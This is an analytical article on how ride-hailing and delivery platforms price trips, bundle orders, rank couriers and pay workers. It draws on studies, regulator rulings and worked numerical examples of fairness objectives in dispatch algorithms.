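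Sellers (2026), in *Uber's insurance story has a $5.8 billion problem*, reports Sherman's finding that the day and time of a trip made no significant difference to the charge for insurance and operations. The charge was $3.00 higher when the fare was $10 above average, and $4.30 higher when driver pay was $10 below average. If both happened on the same trip, Uber would have $20 more to divide, and about $7.30 of it would appear on the receipt as insurance and operations.

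The trips were too similar for differences in crash risk to explain this. The charge seems to depend partly on how much money is left after the driver is paid. Uber says the amount is "not specifically tied to per-trip insurance costs", according to Jalopnik. That makes the charge a poor guide to the cost of insuring any one trip, but it doesn't show that Uber exaggerates its total insurance bill, because Uber could be spreading a real bill across trips in proportion to what it earns on them.

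Evidence on the total is also disputed. Sellers cites the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, which found that Uber's self-insurance reserves grew from $6.7 billion to $12.5 billion in two years, while about $4.1 billion moved from reserves to unrestricted cash. Larger reserves could mean that Uber expects more claims or that it sets aside more than it needs. *How lawsuit abuse and insurance costs are driving up rideshare fares*, a paid article on Axios that puts Uber's case, says that insurance takes about a third of a fare in California and New Jersey but only 5 per cent in Washington, DC. If insurance explains most of the gap between fares and pay, drivers in Washington should get a much larger share of the fare than drivers in those two states. Comparing receipts from the three places could test this.

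The way Uber and Lyft spread insurance costs also affects passengers. Gridwise's *The 2026 Insurance Fees Report* (2026) finds that insurance makes up 18.3 per cent of the customer's price in Chicago's 20 poorest zip codes, compared with 12.5 per cent elsewhere, although trip distances are similar. Crashes may be more common or more expensive in those areas, or the method of dividing insurance costs may assign more of them to those trips.

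### Different prices for the same ride

Consumer Reports also tested whether passengers see different prices for the same trip. In March and April 2026, volunteers checked 30 routes across 17 states, half on Uber and half on Lyft, usually within six minutes of each other. Every route had at least two groups of prices that were 5 per cent or more apart. The median gap between the highest and lowest groups was 42.4 per cent.

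The first published figure was about 50 per cent. Uber then used the anonymised data to identify the volunteers, looked up their quotes and found three errors. One volunteer, for example, had checked prices for pre-booked rides, which usually cost more. If Uber can look up each quote, it can probably also find out why two volunteers saw different prices.

The gap between the highest and lowest prices on a route can make the typical difference look larger than it is. On one New York route, 17 of 29 volunteers saw prices within two cents of one another, and most of the rest saw lower ones. The more people check a route, the more likely one of them is to get an unusual price.

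Discounts also accounted for much of the spread. At 5:47 p.m. in the Phoenix area, 18 volunteers saw Uber base prices of roughly $55 to $60, a difference of about 9 per cent. After discounts, prices ranged from $41.21 to $56.96, a difference of 38 per cent. On a Lyft route in Atlanta, base prices varied by 16 per cent within one minute, and discounts brought the lowest price down to $2.28.

Lyft and Uber both say that they personalise discounts but not base prices. Consumer Reports does not dispute this, and its test could not settle it because the volunteers could not see how many drivers were available, how far away they were or which routes the software expected them to take. The test showed that prices varied, in some cases because of personalised discounts, but not that the platforms personalised base fares. Evidence of targeting would be stronger if the same people repeatedly got higher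 base prices on different routes.

Uber says its prices change nearly every second, so no two requests are the same. Lyft says dozens of people checking one route could have raised the apparent demand. Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who has audited both companies, doubts that a few dozen people could have had so large an effect. Many volunteers also saw almost exactly the same price, which is hard to explain if prices were constantly changing.

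Some of the discounts may have been fake. On a Florida route, one passenger saw $82.08 crossed out and replaced with $65.95, while 40 others saw prices of $65.93 to $65.99. Consumer Reports judged 12.4 per cent of the advertised discounts to be fake in this way. Uber denies this and says labels such as "Fares lower than usual" compare the fare with past fares. Inflated original prices would also distort the take rates of researchers who, like the Oxford team, calculate them from the price before discounts.

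### City trip records

New York and Chicago require platforms to hand over trip records, so researchers there don't have to rely on data from volunteers. In 2023 the UCLA Labor Center analysed about 50 million Uber and Lyft trips in New York. It found that the companies' share of fares rose from 9 per cent in February 2019, when the city's minimum pay rule took effect, to 20.7 per cent in April 2022. Uber put its own share that month at 16.4 per cent and said that government fees took more than 18 per cent of what passengers paid, according to The City (2023). Both figures for the companies' share are well below most other US estimates, but they are older and come from a city that regulates pay.

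Dang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers' Earning and Work Patterns*, used Chicago's records from 2018 to 2023. Passengers' spending per hour of driving peaked in August 2021 and declined gradually from mid-2022, which does not fit the claim that Uber's new pricing made every city more expensive. The records include neither drivers' pay nor the platform's share, so this decline doesn't show what happened to drivers.

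The paper nevertheless reports a decline in drivers' inflation-adjusted income, using passengers' payments as a stand-in. The researchers also created hypothetical drivers by stringing together nearby trips and adding 15 minutes of waiting to each one. A group of these drivers on the South Side earned as little as $12.74 an hour in 2023. If the waiting time is about right, real drivers would have earned less, because the platform takes its share of passengers' payments first.

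Drivers Union's *Taking Seattle for a Ride* (2025) used tax summaries that Seattle drivers had received from Uber, covering more than 1.4 million trips, and found that the average amount Uber took per trip rose steeply from $4.69 in 2019. The union published this to counter Uber's claim that minimum pay rules had made rides expensive. Both the pay rules and Uber's larger cut could have raised prices.

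National data for 2025 are more favourable to the platforms on pay. Drivers' hourly pay rose by 3.6 per cent, according to Gridwise figures cited by Consumer Reports. That was much less than the 9.6 per cent rise in average fares, but slightly more than the 2.7 per cent rise in US consumer prices.

### Why the results don't reveal an objective

In both the British and Colorado studies, driver pay often did not rise in proportion to the fare. In Britain, Uber took a larger share of the fare on expensive trips. In Colorado, its most common share was higher during surges and on airport trips. The average take rate held steady in Britain, fell in Colorado after 2022 and rose for Sherman's three drivers.

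Very different objectives could lead a platform to take a larger cut of expensive trips. Software that maximises the platform's margin would charge more when passengers will pay more, and raise driver pay only enough to get the trip accepted. Software that maximises completed trips while breaking even overall would also take more from those passengers, but would use the money to subsidise trips where the fare does not cover the driver's pay. The trips on which Uber lost money in Britain fit the second objective, but they also fit the first if a cheap ride today keeps a passenger who will pay more next month.

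Consumer Reports puts Uber's 2025 profit from ride-hailing at just under $7.9 billion, almost four times the 2019 figure, so the company is clearly not aiming just to break even. It could still give some weight to completed trips or driver pay, but its profit doesn't show how much.

The records also leave out which other drivers the software could have sent, what it would have paid them and how long each passenger would have waited. A driver's file from Uber can show what a completed trip paid and what the passenger was charged, but a researcher would need the missing information as well to work out what trade-offs the software made.

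## What do delivery algorithms trade off?

A courier who carries several orders at once drives less, but some of the food takes longer to arrive and cools on the way. Unlike a ride, a delivery also can't start until the restaurant has cooked the meal, and the platform promises an arrival time before it knows how long the cooking and driving will take. *Emerging Optimization Problems for Distribution in Same-day Delivery* (2024), a research review, treats unpredictable cooking times as a major difficulty. If a meal is late, the courier has to wait and may be late to every later stop. One method in the review delays choosing a courier until the software has more information about when the food will be ready.

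### Carrying two orders at once

Suppose a restaurant has meals ready for two customers, who each live ten minutes from the restaurant and five minutes from each other. Couriers return to the restaurant after their last drop-off.

| | Two couriers, one meal each | One courier, two separate trips | One courier, both meals together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer 1's meal arrives after | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
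| Customer 2's meal arrives after | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Courier time, including the return | 40 minutes | 40 minutes | 25 minutes |

If two couriers are free, bundling the orders saves 15 minutes of courier time but makes Customer 2 wait five minutes longer. Software that weighs only these two effects will bundle the orders unless it gives a customer's minute more than three times the weight of a courier's. If only one courier is free, bundling means Customer 2's meal arrives 15 minutes sooner and nobody loses. Weinstein describes both situations at DoorDash. When couriers are scarce, bundling can speed up deliveries. At other times, the company may slightly delay an order to give couriers more chances to earn, provided it still keeps its promise to the customer.

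Whether the courier earns more depends on how the platform pays. If it pays $5 an order, a courier who carries one meal at a time earns $15 an hour in this example, and the two meals cost the platform $10.

| Pay rule | Courier's pay for the bundle | Courier's pay per hour on the job | Platform saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 for each order | $10.00 | $24 | $0 |
| $5 for one order, $2.50 for the extra one | $7.50 | $18 | $2.50 |
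| $15 an hour | $6.25 | $15 | $3.75 |

Paying the full $5 for each order gives the courier the whole benefit of bundling, while hourly pay gives it to the platform. If the extra order paid only $1.25, a courier on per-order pay would also be back at $15 an hour. None of these pay rules helps the other courier, who now has no order to deliver. On a quiet evening, two couriers could have earned $5 each, but bundling gives one of them $10 and leaves the other on standby.

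Bundling saves less courier time when a kitchen runs late. Suppose Customer 2's meal is ready eight minutes late and the courier waits for it with Customer 1's meal in the bag. The meals arrive after 18 and 23 minutes. Compared with sending a second courier just as the late meal is ready, bundling now saves only seven minutes of courier time and makes the customers wait a combined 13 minutes longer. At $5 an order, the courier's pay falls from $24 to about $18 an hour. If the platform instead paid $15 an hour, it would pay $2 for the eight-minute wait and the courier would lose no pay.

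Foodinho, which runs the Glovo delivery platform in Italy, told inspectors in 2019 that it paid couriers 5 cents for each minute they waited at a restaurant after the first 10 to 15, according to Garante Privacy's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Foodinho s.r.l* (2021), an order from Italy's data protection authority. That rate is €3 an hour, and a courier would have earned nothing for an eight-minute wait.

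### What the published objectives count

Jin (2020), in *Next-Generation Optimization for Dasher Dispatch at DoorDash*, explains that DoorDash's earlier matching method assigned one delivery to a route at a time. A faster solver let the company consider routes with two or more deliveries, scored on both delivery speed and efficient use of couriers' time. Weinstein adds that, because errors in predicting kitchen, travel and acceptance times add up along a route, the score includes a penalty for complicated routes, which protects customers from the riskiest bundles.

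Neither Jin nor Weinstein gives the weights. (The weight of 0.9 on delivery time that Wu and colleagues published belongs to a newer learning system, which adjusts the dispatch score.)

DoorDash also sets a target level of bundling when it plans couriers' bonuses, called peak pay. Its planning software chooses both for nearly half a million combinations of place and time. Because bundling lets the same couriers deliver more orders, the software can increase it instead of offering a bonus to attract more couriers. Couriers would then be busier without the bonus, although those paid in full for each order could still earn more per hour.

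Researchers have published more exact objectives, and the differences between them affect who waits. *Batching and Matching for Food Delivery in Dynamic Road Networks* (2020), which uses data from the Indian platform Swiggy, minimises "extra delivery time", the time an order takes beyond the fastest possible delivery (cooking time plus the shortest drive). *When to Match* (2026), which uses two months of 2015 orders from a Shanghai food platform, minimises the minutes by which deliveries miss their promised time. In *Partially Observable Learning for Multi-Platform Dispatch Optimization* (2026), the platform pays the customer a fixed share of the order's value when an order is late. The software maximises what the platform has left after paying couriers and compensation, while trying to keep couriers' average travel distance low.

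A hypothetical $30 order needs 20 minutes of cooking and ten minutes of driving. The platform has promised to deliver it within 40 minutes and pays 10 per cent compensation if it is late.

| What the objective counts | Arrives after 38 minutes | Arrives after 41 minutes | Arrives after 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total delivery time | 38 minutes | 41 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Extra delivery time | 8 minutes | 11 minutes | 30 minutes |
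| Time past the promise | 0 minutes | 1 minute | 20 minutes |
| Compensation | $0 | $3 | $3 |

If software minimizes only the time past the promised delivery time, delivering a 40-minute order in 30 minutes doesn't improve its score, so it can use the spare ten minutes to bundle orders. If it minimizes only compensation for late orders, further delay to an order that is already a minute late adds nothing to the total. The software would therefore put that order off for a while to deliver another on time. It would also prioritize a $60 order over a $15 one, because the compensation is four times as large.

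None of these four measures directly counts the time a courier spends waiting for food. *Batching and Matching* reports couriers' waiting time and distance as separate results, outside the objective. If a courier stands at the counter for 15 minutes and leaves the moment the food is ready, the extra delivery time can still be zero. On a busy night the wait has an indirect cost, because that courier can't carry anything else. On a quiet afternoon it costs the software nothing. (These are research models, and the platforms' live systems may count other things.)

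Other objectives in the research review include the number of orders delivered and the cost per order, which is total courier pay divided by deliveries. An algorithm designed to minimise cost per order scores worse whenever pay per delivery rises.

### How a promised time affects safety

*When to Match* subtracts the time an order waits for dispatch from the time left to deliver it. If the platform promises a meal in 40 minutes and holds the order for 10 while it looks for a better match, the courier has 30 minutes left. Waiting may produce a more efficient route, but the courier has to make up the time.

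Suppose the courier then spends 15 minutes getting to the restaurant and collecting the food, which leaves 15 minutes for a six-kilometre ride. At 20 kilometres an hour the ride takes 18 minutes, so the courier has to average 24 to arrive on time. If the platform fines couriers $3 for a late delivery, riding three minutes faster saves the courier $3, a rate of $60 an hour. That is four times the $15 that couriers earned in the earlier example. The fine gives couriers a financial reason to ride faster, but the platform assigns no value to their safety unless its objective counts crashes.

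Without the ten-minute hold, the same courier would have had 25 minutes for the ride. A longer promised time can therefore make the job safer, but only if the courier gets the extra minutes. The software might instead use them to hold orders longer and bundle more together. Customers may also order elsewhere if the promised time is too long, so the platform has a commercial reason to keep it short. One remedy is to give the customer an estimate and judge the courier against a separate, more generous limit that starts when the food is ready.

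### Meituan's time limits and fines

In 2020 the Chinese magazine *Renwu* reported that the country's two big food-delivery platforms, Meituan and Ele.me, had kept shortening the time they allowed for deliveries, and that couriers were breaking traffic rules to deliver on time. The report caused a public outcry.

Meituan later said it set delivery time limits by estimating the journey time in four ways, taking the longest estimate and adding a buffer (Seow and Zhang, 2021). The company also said it put couriers' safety first and let them contest unfair fines. But one courier told Seow and Zhang that "if there are delays, riders take the blame", and that the system made it hard to refuse orders from slow restaurants. Another said complaining was useless.

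Both accounts could be accurate. Even the longest of four estimates is too short if all four leave out a slow kitchen or a broken lift. And if the estimates are based on past trips, couriers who speed to meet today's limit make tomorrow's limit look reasonable. It is unclear from Meituan's statement whether its estimates correct for this.

In 2021 China's internet regulator announced plans for tighter controls on technology companies. Meituan then said it would "optimise" its algorithm strategy and give couriers bigger allowances to help them avoid dangerous conditions.

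Three years later, the company piloted a system that prompts couriers to rest after a certain time and logs them off if they continue too long, according to TechNode's *Meituan pilots policy to log off overworked delivery riders automatically* (2024). The article also cites an academic survey of 1,209 people in which more than a third of couriers had been in an accident. The survey is independent evidence that the work is dangerous, but it doesn't show how many of the accidents were due to deadlines or long hours.

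Forced log-offs conflict with pay incentives to keep working. TechNode notes that platforms typically raise pay after a courier completes a certain number of orders. A courier logged off just short of that number loses the higher pay as well as the remaining hours of work. Some might switch to a rival app and keep riding, and a limit that covers only one app would not count those hours.

Meituan has also promised to stop fining couriers for late deliveries. It started with its Express couriers, replacing their fines with a points system in 80 cities by the end of December 2024, according to TechNode's *Meituan addresses rider conditions with pledge to end delivery time penalties* (2024). Meituan first tried the system for crowdsourced couriers in Quanzhou, where they gained points for punctual deliveries and lost them for late ones, according to TMTPost's *Meituan to Fully Eliminate Overtime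 Penalties for Delivery Riders* (2025). The trial had reached 22 cities by August 2025, when the company pledged to abolish the fines by the end of the year. China Daily put the figure at more than 30 cities in October and reported that Ele.me was testing points too. JD.com, a newer competitor, ran its own trial without late fines, according to Sixth Tone's *Never Too Late*.

Points may put less pressure on couriers than fines, because a late order no longer directly reduces their pay. But if points determine bonuses or access to good orders, being late still costs couriers money, only later and less visibly. Couriers could work out the value of a minute from a fine, but to do so from points, they would need to know what the points can buy. The company's announcements describe the rules, but measuring the effect on safety would require accident rates, speeds and earnings from the same cities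 before and after the change.

### How Italian platforms ranked couriers

Some platforms make couriers book shifts, so a courier's ranking can matter before any order arrives. *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm* (Purificato, 2021) reports that until November 2020, Deliveroo in Italy offered the following week's shifts in three rounds. Couriers with the highest scores could book from 11 a.m. The others had to wait until 3 p.m. or 5 p.m. and choose from what was left.

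The score had two parts, reliability and participation. Reliability fell when a courier booked a shift and failed to log in during its first 15 minutes. Participation depended on how often the courier was available between 8 p.m. and 10 p.m. from Friday to Sunday. Couriers could cancel a shift without harming their score if they gave 24 hours' notice.

Three unions took Deliveroo to court in Bologna, arguing that its booking software was "blind" to the reasons for an absence. It rated couriers who joined a strike, fell ill or had to look after a child as less reliable, just as it did those who simply didn't turn up. In December 2020 the court ruled that the booking system was discriminatory and ordered Deliveroo to publish the decision and pay the unions compensation. Deliveroo had dropped the system, which it called a "historic optional booking model", about eight weeks before the ruling,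 according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Italian court rules against 'discriminatory' rider-ranking algorithm*.

A reliability score has a purpose, because a courier who misses a shift may leave customers waiting and has taken a place that someone else wanted. But the platform can treat strikes and illness differently only if it knows about them, and couriers may not want to tell it. Deliveroo could have avoided this problem by ignoring a certain number of absences, whatever the reason, or by not using absences to decide who books shifts first.

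Foodinho ranked its couriers in a similar way, and inspectors obtained the weights it used. The 2019 figures come from the authority's 2021 order. The Florence figures come from Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), which followed an investigation into the account of Sebastian Galassi, a courier who died in a road accident during a delivery in 2022.

| Part of the score | Weight in 2019 | Weight in Florence, 2023 inspection |
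|---|---|---|
| Orders delivered | 10% | 45% |
| Customer ratings | 15% | 33% |
| Work at busy times | 35% | 17% |
| Missed shifts | – | 5% |
| "Productivity of the platform" | 35% | – |
| Restaurant and shop ratings | 5% | – |

In the Florence version, each part of the score ran from 0 to 5. The busy times came to six hours a week, usually Saturday and Sunday dinner. Under these weights, a courier who could never work those hours lost up to 0.85 points of the total, as much as if their customer rating had been 2.6 points lower. This would have been hard on a parent without weekend childcare, however good their service.

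Foodinho also rescaled each part of a courier's score using the lowest and highest values among couriers in the city. If customer ratings ranged from 4 to 5, a 4 became 0, a 4.9 became 4.5 and a 5 stayed the same. Where most couriers had good ratings, one or two unhappy customers could therefore move someone a long way down the ranking. In 2019, customer complaints that a courier was unprofessional or had carried the goods badly lowered the score, but complaints about slow delivery did not.

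Foodinho gave orders delivered 45 per cent of the weight in a courier's score, which may also have helped couriers who scored well early to stay ahead. A courier with a high score could book the busiest shifts, deliver more orders and so keep a high score. The company reduced this effect, at least in 2019, by reserving some places in each shift that any courier could book, regardless of score.

The authority concluded that the score and the software that assigned orders both made automated decisions that significantly affected couriers' work. To assign orders during a shift, the software used the courier's vehicle, position, distance to the pickup, delivery distance and phone battery. Foodinho argued that staff could intervene, but its own expert had found 198 manual changes across Italy in a week, which the authority considered far too few for a workforce of thousands to count as human control.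 The authority also rejected Foodinho's argument that couriers were free to choose their shifts, because some shifts in Rome and Milan filled up every day and couriers with low scores could not get them.

The authority also objected to the use of customer ratings, because customers may be prejudiced, and to strict performance measures, which can disadvantage couriers because of age, sex or health. Foodinho said that its parameters took no account of such characteristics, even indirectly. Bias could plausibly enter the score in these ways, but the authority did not measure whether, for example, older couriers in Florence ranked lower.

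In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho €2.6 million and ordered it to let couriers contest automated decisions and to guard against discriminatory ratings, according to Garante Privacy's *Abstract of Italian SA’s order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l*. A Milan court annulled that fine in 2022, according to the legal journal Giustizia Insieme, but in December 2023 the company said the case was still before the courts. In 2024 the authority imposed a second fine, of €5 million, for misusing the data of more than 35,000 couriers, according to University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Privacy Supervisor sanctions Foodinho for personal data breaches*. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) records that the authority again required safeguards against discriminatory use of customer ratings.

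Deliveroo received a separate €2.5 million fine, partly because it was not open about the algorithms that managed about 8,000 couriers, according to IAPP's *Garante serves up 2.5M euro fine over gig worker privacy*.

### Shipt's new pay formula

Couriers can sometimes uncover the effects of a new pay formula themselves. Shipt, an American company owned by the retailer Target, pays people to shop for groceries and deliver them. It used to pay $5 per order plus 7.5 per cent of the customer's bill, so a $100 order paid $12.50. In 2020 it switched to a formula it did not publish. In *Bargaining with the Black-Box* (2022), Calacci and Pentland describe working with couriers' organisers to find out who gained and who lost.

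Couriers texted screenshots of their pay to a chatbot, which extracted the figures. Because the screenshots showed each customer's bill, the researchers could calculate what the courier would have earned on every order under the old formula. After removing unreliable records, they had 5,271 orders from 140 couriers, including 3,119 paid under the new formula. Some couriers had been paid under the new formula since February, months before its official launch.

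The average courier earned 57 cents more per order than they would have under the old formula. But about 41 per cent of couriers earned less, and half of those lost at least 10 per cent. The same people tended to lose week after week, so the losses did not simply even out over time.

Shipt said the new model "better accounts for the effort it takes to complete and deliver orders", according to MIT Media Lab's *Shipt’s effort-based model is cutting pay for 40% of workers, study shows*. The factors Shipt listed included driving time, busy periods and the number of products. This aim is reasonable because a few bottles of expensive wine take less work than a trolley of cheap groceries. Under the old formula, a $200 order of wine paid $20 and a $60 order of groceries paid $9.50. If an effort-based formula paid $14 for the wine and $16 for the groceries, average pay for the two orders would rise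 by 25 cents, but a courier who mostly delivered wine would lose $6 on each wine order.

Calacci and Pentland's data fit that explanation but can't confirm it, because the researchers did not collect driving distance or time spent shopping. They found no pattern by state in the changes in pay. Organisers recruited the couriers through online forums during a campaign against the new formula, so people whose pay had fallen may have been more likely to take part. The 41 per cent may be too high for Shipt as a whole. The comparison for each order is more reliable, since it doesn't depend on who joined.

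The study also estimated that 35 per cent of shifts paid less than the state minimum wage. That figure leaves out tips, which averaged about $10 an order and would have lifted many shifts above the minimum. It also counts all the time between a courier's first and last delivery of the day, including breaks and work for other apps. On the other hand, it doesn't subtract fuel or other costs.

### Parcel routes and drivers' knowledge

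Parcel companies know most of their stops before the van leaves, so their software mainly decides the order of the stops. UPS's system, ORION, looks for an order that keeps mileage low and still meets the promised delivery times. Drivers may know things the map doesn't show, such as a loading bay that closes at noon or a parking space that serves three buildings.

Suppose the software's route covers 40 miles and takes eight hours, while the driver's own route covers 42 miles but takes 20 minutes less because it needs fewer parking stops. Software that minimizes only miles will choose the slower route. UPS pays its American drivers by the hour, so it has a reason to prefer the faster one. A company that paid by the parcel would have less reason to, because the driver would work the extra 20 minutes for no extra pay.

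Amazon has tried learning from drivers directly. In 2021 it ran a public contest with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which teams used thousands of past routes to predict the order in which experienced drivers would visit their stops. The organisers scored entries on how closely they matched good drivers' actual routes. This approach captures local knowledge without anyone having to list or weight it. But if those drivers skipped breaks or parked dangerously to finish on time, software that copies them may plan routes that only work if the next driver does the same.

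## What does it cost to put fairness into the objective?

Researchers have tried adding a fairness term to dispatch objectives that would otherwise count only totals, such as earnings or completed trips. The effect depends heavily on what the term equalizes and for whom.

### Definitions that disagree

A hypothetical platform has two drivers. Driver A is logged in for ten hours and Driver B for five. The software can divide the day's trips between them in five ways, each of which is best by a different measure.

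| Best plan for | Driver A | Driver B | Total | Pay per logged-in hour, A and B | Average wait, centre and suburb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total earnings | $300 | $100 | $400 | $30, $20 | 3 min, 12 min |
| Smallest variance in earnings | $150 | $150 | $300 | $15, $30 | 5 min, 10 min |
| Worst-off driver | $200 | $160 | $360 | $20, $32 | 4 min, 10 min |
| Earnings in proportion to time | $250 | $125 | $375 | $25, $25 | 4 min, 11 min |
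| Equal waits across neighbourhoods | $270 | $80 | $350 | $27, $16 | 6 min, 6 min |

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. In the plan with the highest total, each driver's earnings are $100 from the $200 mean, so the variance is 10,000. The variance is zero when both earn $150. But both drivers would earn more under the plan that is best for the worst-off driver, so software that only minimises variance can leave every driver worse off.

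Putting the worst-off driver first, which researchers call max-min fairness, avoids that result, but it doesn't account for the fact that Driver B earns less partly because they work half as long. Sharing earnings in proportion to logged-in time does account for this, and amounts to equal pay per logged-in hour. Equal pay per hour on jobs leaves out unpaid waiting. Suppose that under the highest-total plan Driver A spends 7.5 hours on jobs and Driver B spends 2.5. Each then earns $40 an hour on jobs, although Driver B spends half the shift waiting unpaid.

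Measures of fairness also depend on what is compared and over what period. *Distributed Fair Assignment and Rebalancing for Mobility-on-Demand Systems via an Auction-based Method* (2024) measures both the worst-off vehicle and the spread between vehicles, using passengers carried rather than pay. *Long-term Fairness in Ride-Hailing Platform* (2024) uses the variance of earnings over a week, on the grounds that drivers care more about weekly than daily earnings. If one driver earns $100 on Monday and $200 on Tuesday, and another earns the reverse, their earnings differ by $100 each day but are equal over the two days.

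None of the measures of driver pay protects passengers. In the table, the suburb's wait is shortest under the plan that leaves Driver B with only $80. *FairVizARD* (Kumar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes the same conflict, in which software that keeps drivers in busy areas to raise their revenue is unfair to passengers elsewhere. The paper proposes a measure called zonal fairness, which is the share of requests served on the worst-served route between any two areas. If the software serves 40 per cent of requests from one suburb to the hospital and 95 per cent on every other route, the city scores 40 per cent.

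### The price of fairness

In 2011 Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis gave the loss a name and a formula:

$$\text{price of fairness}=\frac{\text{best attainable total}-\text{total under the fair plan}}{\text{best attainable total}}$$

If the total is driver earnings, the price in the example is 25 per cent for the smallest variance, 12.5 per cent for equal waits, 10 per cent for the worst-off driver and about 6 per cent for pay in proportion to time. These percentages don't show which driver gains and which loses. Moving from the highest total to pay in proportion to time costs Driver A $50 and gives Driver B $25.

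Bertsimas and colleagues also worked out how high the price can go. For *n* people who could each get the same amount if the software favoured them alone, the price is at most:

$$1-\frac{4n}{(n+1)^2}\ \text{ for max-min fairness},\qquad 1-\frac{2\sqrt{n}-1}{n}\ \text{ for proportional fairness}$$

Proportional fairness here means choosing the division of earnings from which any change would bring percentage losses that add up to at least as much as the percentage gains. This division also maximises the product of everyone's earnings. It does not take hours worked into account.

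| Number of drivers | Highest possible price, max-min | Highest possible price, proportional |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 8.6% |
| 10 | 67% | 47% |
| 100 | 96% | 81% |

The price of fairness can be high because helping one person may greatly reduce what others earn. Suppose ten drivers could each earn up to $100, but every dollar for the tenth costs each of the other nine a dollar. The highest total is $900, with nothing for the tenth driver. Max-min fairness gives everyone $50, which lowers the total to $500, a price of 44 per cent. Proportional fairness gives the tenth driver $10 and the others $90 each, for a total of $820 and a price of 9 per cent. It stops there because another dollar would raise the tenth driver's earnings by 10 per cent but cut the other nine drivers' earnings by about 1.1 per cent each, which also adds up to 10 per cent.

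Cao, Ding and Granot (2023), in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, lowered the limit on the loss of total benefit for two people under proportional fairness from 8.6 to 6.7 per cent. They also found that the largest possible loss occurs when one person could gain a great deal and everyone else very little. All these limits describe the worst case and assume that the software can divide the benefit into shares of any size, which is impossible with a single trip. They show only that fairness could be ruinous in a large city.

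### From worst cases to taxi records

Lesmana, Zhang and Bei (2019), in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in On-Demand Ridesourcing*, calculated a limit for dispatch. Their software starts with an efficient set of pairings between drivers and trips, then looks for a driver whose earnings, including those from the next trip, would fall below a chosen minimum. It gives that driver the trip they have in the fairest set of pairings. If another driver already had that trip, the software moves them to their own trip in the fairest set, and so on until nobody is displaced.

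If the platform wants the worst-off driver to get at least a share λ of the best attainable minimum, this method keeps at least 2/(2 + λ) of the highest total, after a correction for differences in driving to the pickup. Guaranteeing that driver half of the best minimum therefore lowers the total by at most a fifth, and guaranteeing all of it lowers the total by at most a third. Lesmana and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a larger share of the total.

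They then tested the method on New York taxi trips from May 2013, using requests within Manhattan between 5 and 7 p.m. They report a large improvement in fairness with almost no loss of efficiency. But their total includes what drivers earned in earlier rounds, which can make the loss look smaller. If drivers have already earned $900 and a fairer round adds $50 instead of $100, the loss is half of that round's earnings but only 5 per cent of the running total.

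In 2019 Tom Sühr and colleagues studied repeated matchings, where outcomes can be fair over many trips without being fair on every trip. Kumar and colleagues describe this work as addressing fairness to both drivers and passengers. They also cite Vedant Nanda and colleagues (2020) for research on bias against groups based on characteristics such as location, race and gender.

### Smaller gaps, lower pay

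The clearest warning comes from Raman, Shah and Dickerson (2021), in *Data-Driven Methods for Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Ride-Pooling*. They simulated shared rides using New York taxi requests from 2016, and compared four objectives: the number of requests served, total driver income, even service across neighbourhoods, and even income across drivers. The last of these maximised:

$$\text{total income}-\lambda\times\text{variance of income}$$

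A fairness objective narrowed the spread of income, but it did so by lowering everyone's pay. None of the objectives paid the lowest earners more than they got from software that only tried to serve as many requests as possible.

The formula helps to explain this. If two drivers earn $200 and $100, total income is $300 and the variance is 2,500. With λ at one-sixth, a value that Raman and colleagues tested, the score is −117. If both drivers' earnings halve, the total falls to $150 but the variance falls to 625, and the score rises to 46. Halving everyone's pay therefore scores higher than leaving the gap as it was. Dividing the spread by average earnings would remove this incentive, because halving all pay would then leave the measure of inequality unchanged.

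Passengers sometimes gained when the objective evened out driver income. With 50 drivers, that objective served the most requests, both overall and in the worst-served neighbourhood. Raman and colleagues suggest that it steered drivers towards short, cheap trips, so they had time for more trips. With 200 drivers there weren't enough short trips, and maximising the number of requests served did better on both measures.

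Raman and colleagues also tried leaving dispatch alone and redistributing income afterwards. Drivers keep a set fraction of what they earn, and at the end of each day the rest goes to those who earned less than their "value". A driver's value is the amount they add to total income by joining, averaged over every order in which the drivers could have joined. Suppose either Driver 1 or Driver 2 can serve a $10 trip, and either Driver 2 or Driver 3 can serve a $5 trip. If Drivers 1 and 2 take the trips, Driver 3 earns nothing but has a value of $3.33, because the platform would have needed Driver 3 if one of the others had been absent. The method therefore puts a value on standby time. (Drivers 1 and 2 have values of $5.83 each. The paper gives $5 for Driver 1 because of an arithmetic error.)

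When drivers kept between 50 and 90 per cent of their income, most ended up earning close to their value. When they kept 90 per cent, drivers who doubled their value earned 80 per cent more on average, so they still had an incentive to work.

*Dynamic Car Dispatching and Pricing* (2022) gives a smaller example based on DiDi trips in Chengdu, China. Ten drivers start in the same residential district at about 8 a.m. Without sharing, one route would bring a net income of 6.76 and another 3.71. With sharing, every driver gets 4.81, while the total budget stays the same and the platform's revenue remains at its maximum. The price of fairness is zero by the formula above, but a driver on the better route earns 29 per cent less.

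### Fairer waits within a limit

Newer work on passengers tries to protect drivers at the same time. Jiang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *HCRide*, give the software a reward that falls as a passenger's wait grows, and falls further when waits in an area differ from a benchmark:

$$-(1-\alpha)\times\text{wait}\;-\;\alpha\times\text{average squared difference from the benchmark}$$

Squaring makes long waits count heavily. A passenger who waits four minutes longer than the benchmark adds 16 times as much to the squared term as one who waits a minute longer.

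The benchmark for a fair wait in an area rises with the number of passengers for each driver who prefers to work there, so it differs across the city. With other settings equal, if a suburb has four passengers per driver and the centre has two, the fair wait in the suburb is twice as long. This is realistic about supply, but it also means that if drivers avoid a poor neighbourhood, its longer waits count as fair.

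The software infers drivers' preferences from the areas where each has worked. Jiang and colleagues set a hard limit of 15 per cent on trips that would end somewhere the driver rarely goes. They tested the system in simulations based on 1.07 million orders from Shenzhen and 214,000 from New York, and compared it with software that minimises current waiting times.

| Change from the simpler software | Shenzhen | New York |
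|---|---|---|
| Average wait | −5.5% | −7.2% |
| Variation in waits between areas | −13.4% | −15.1% |
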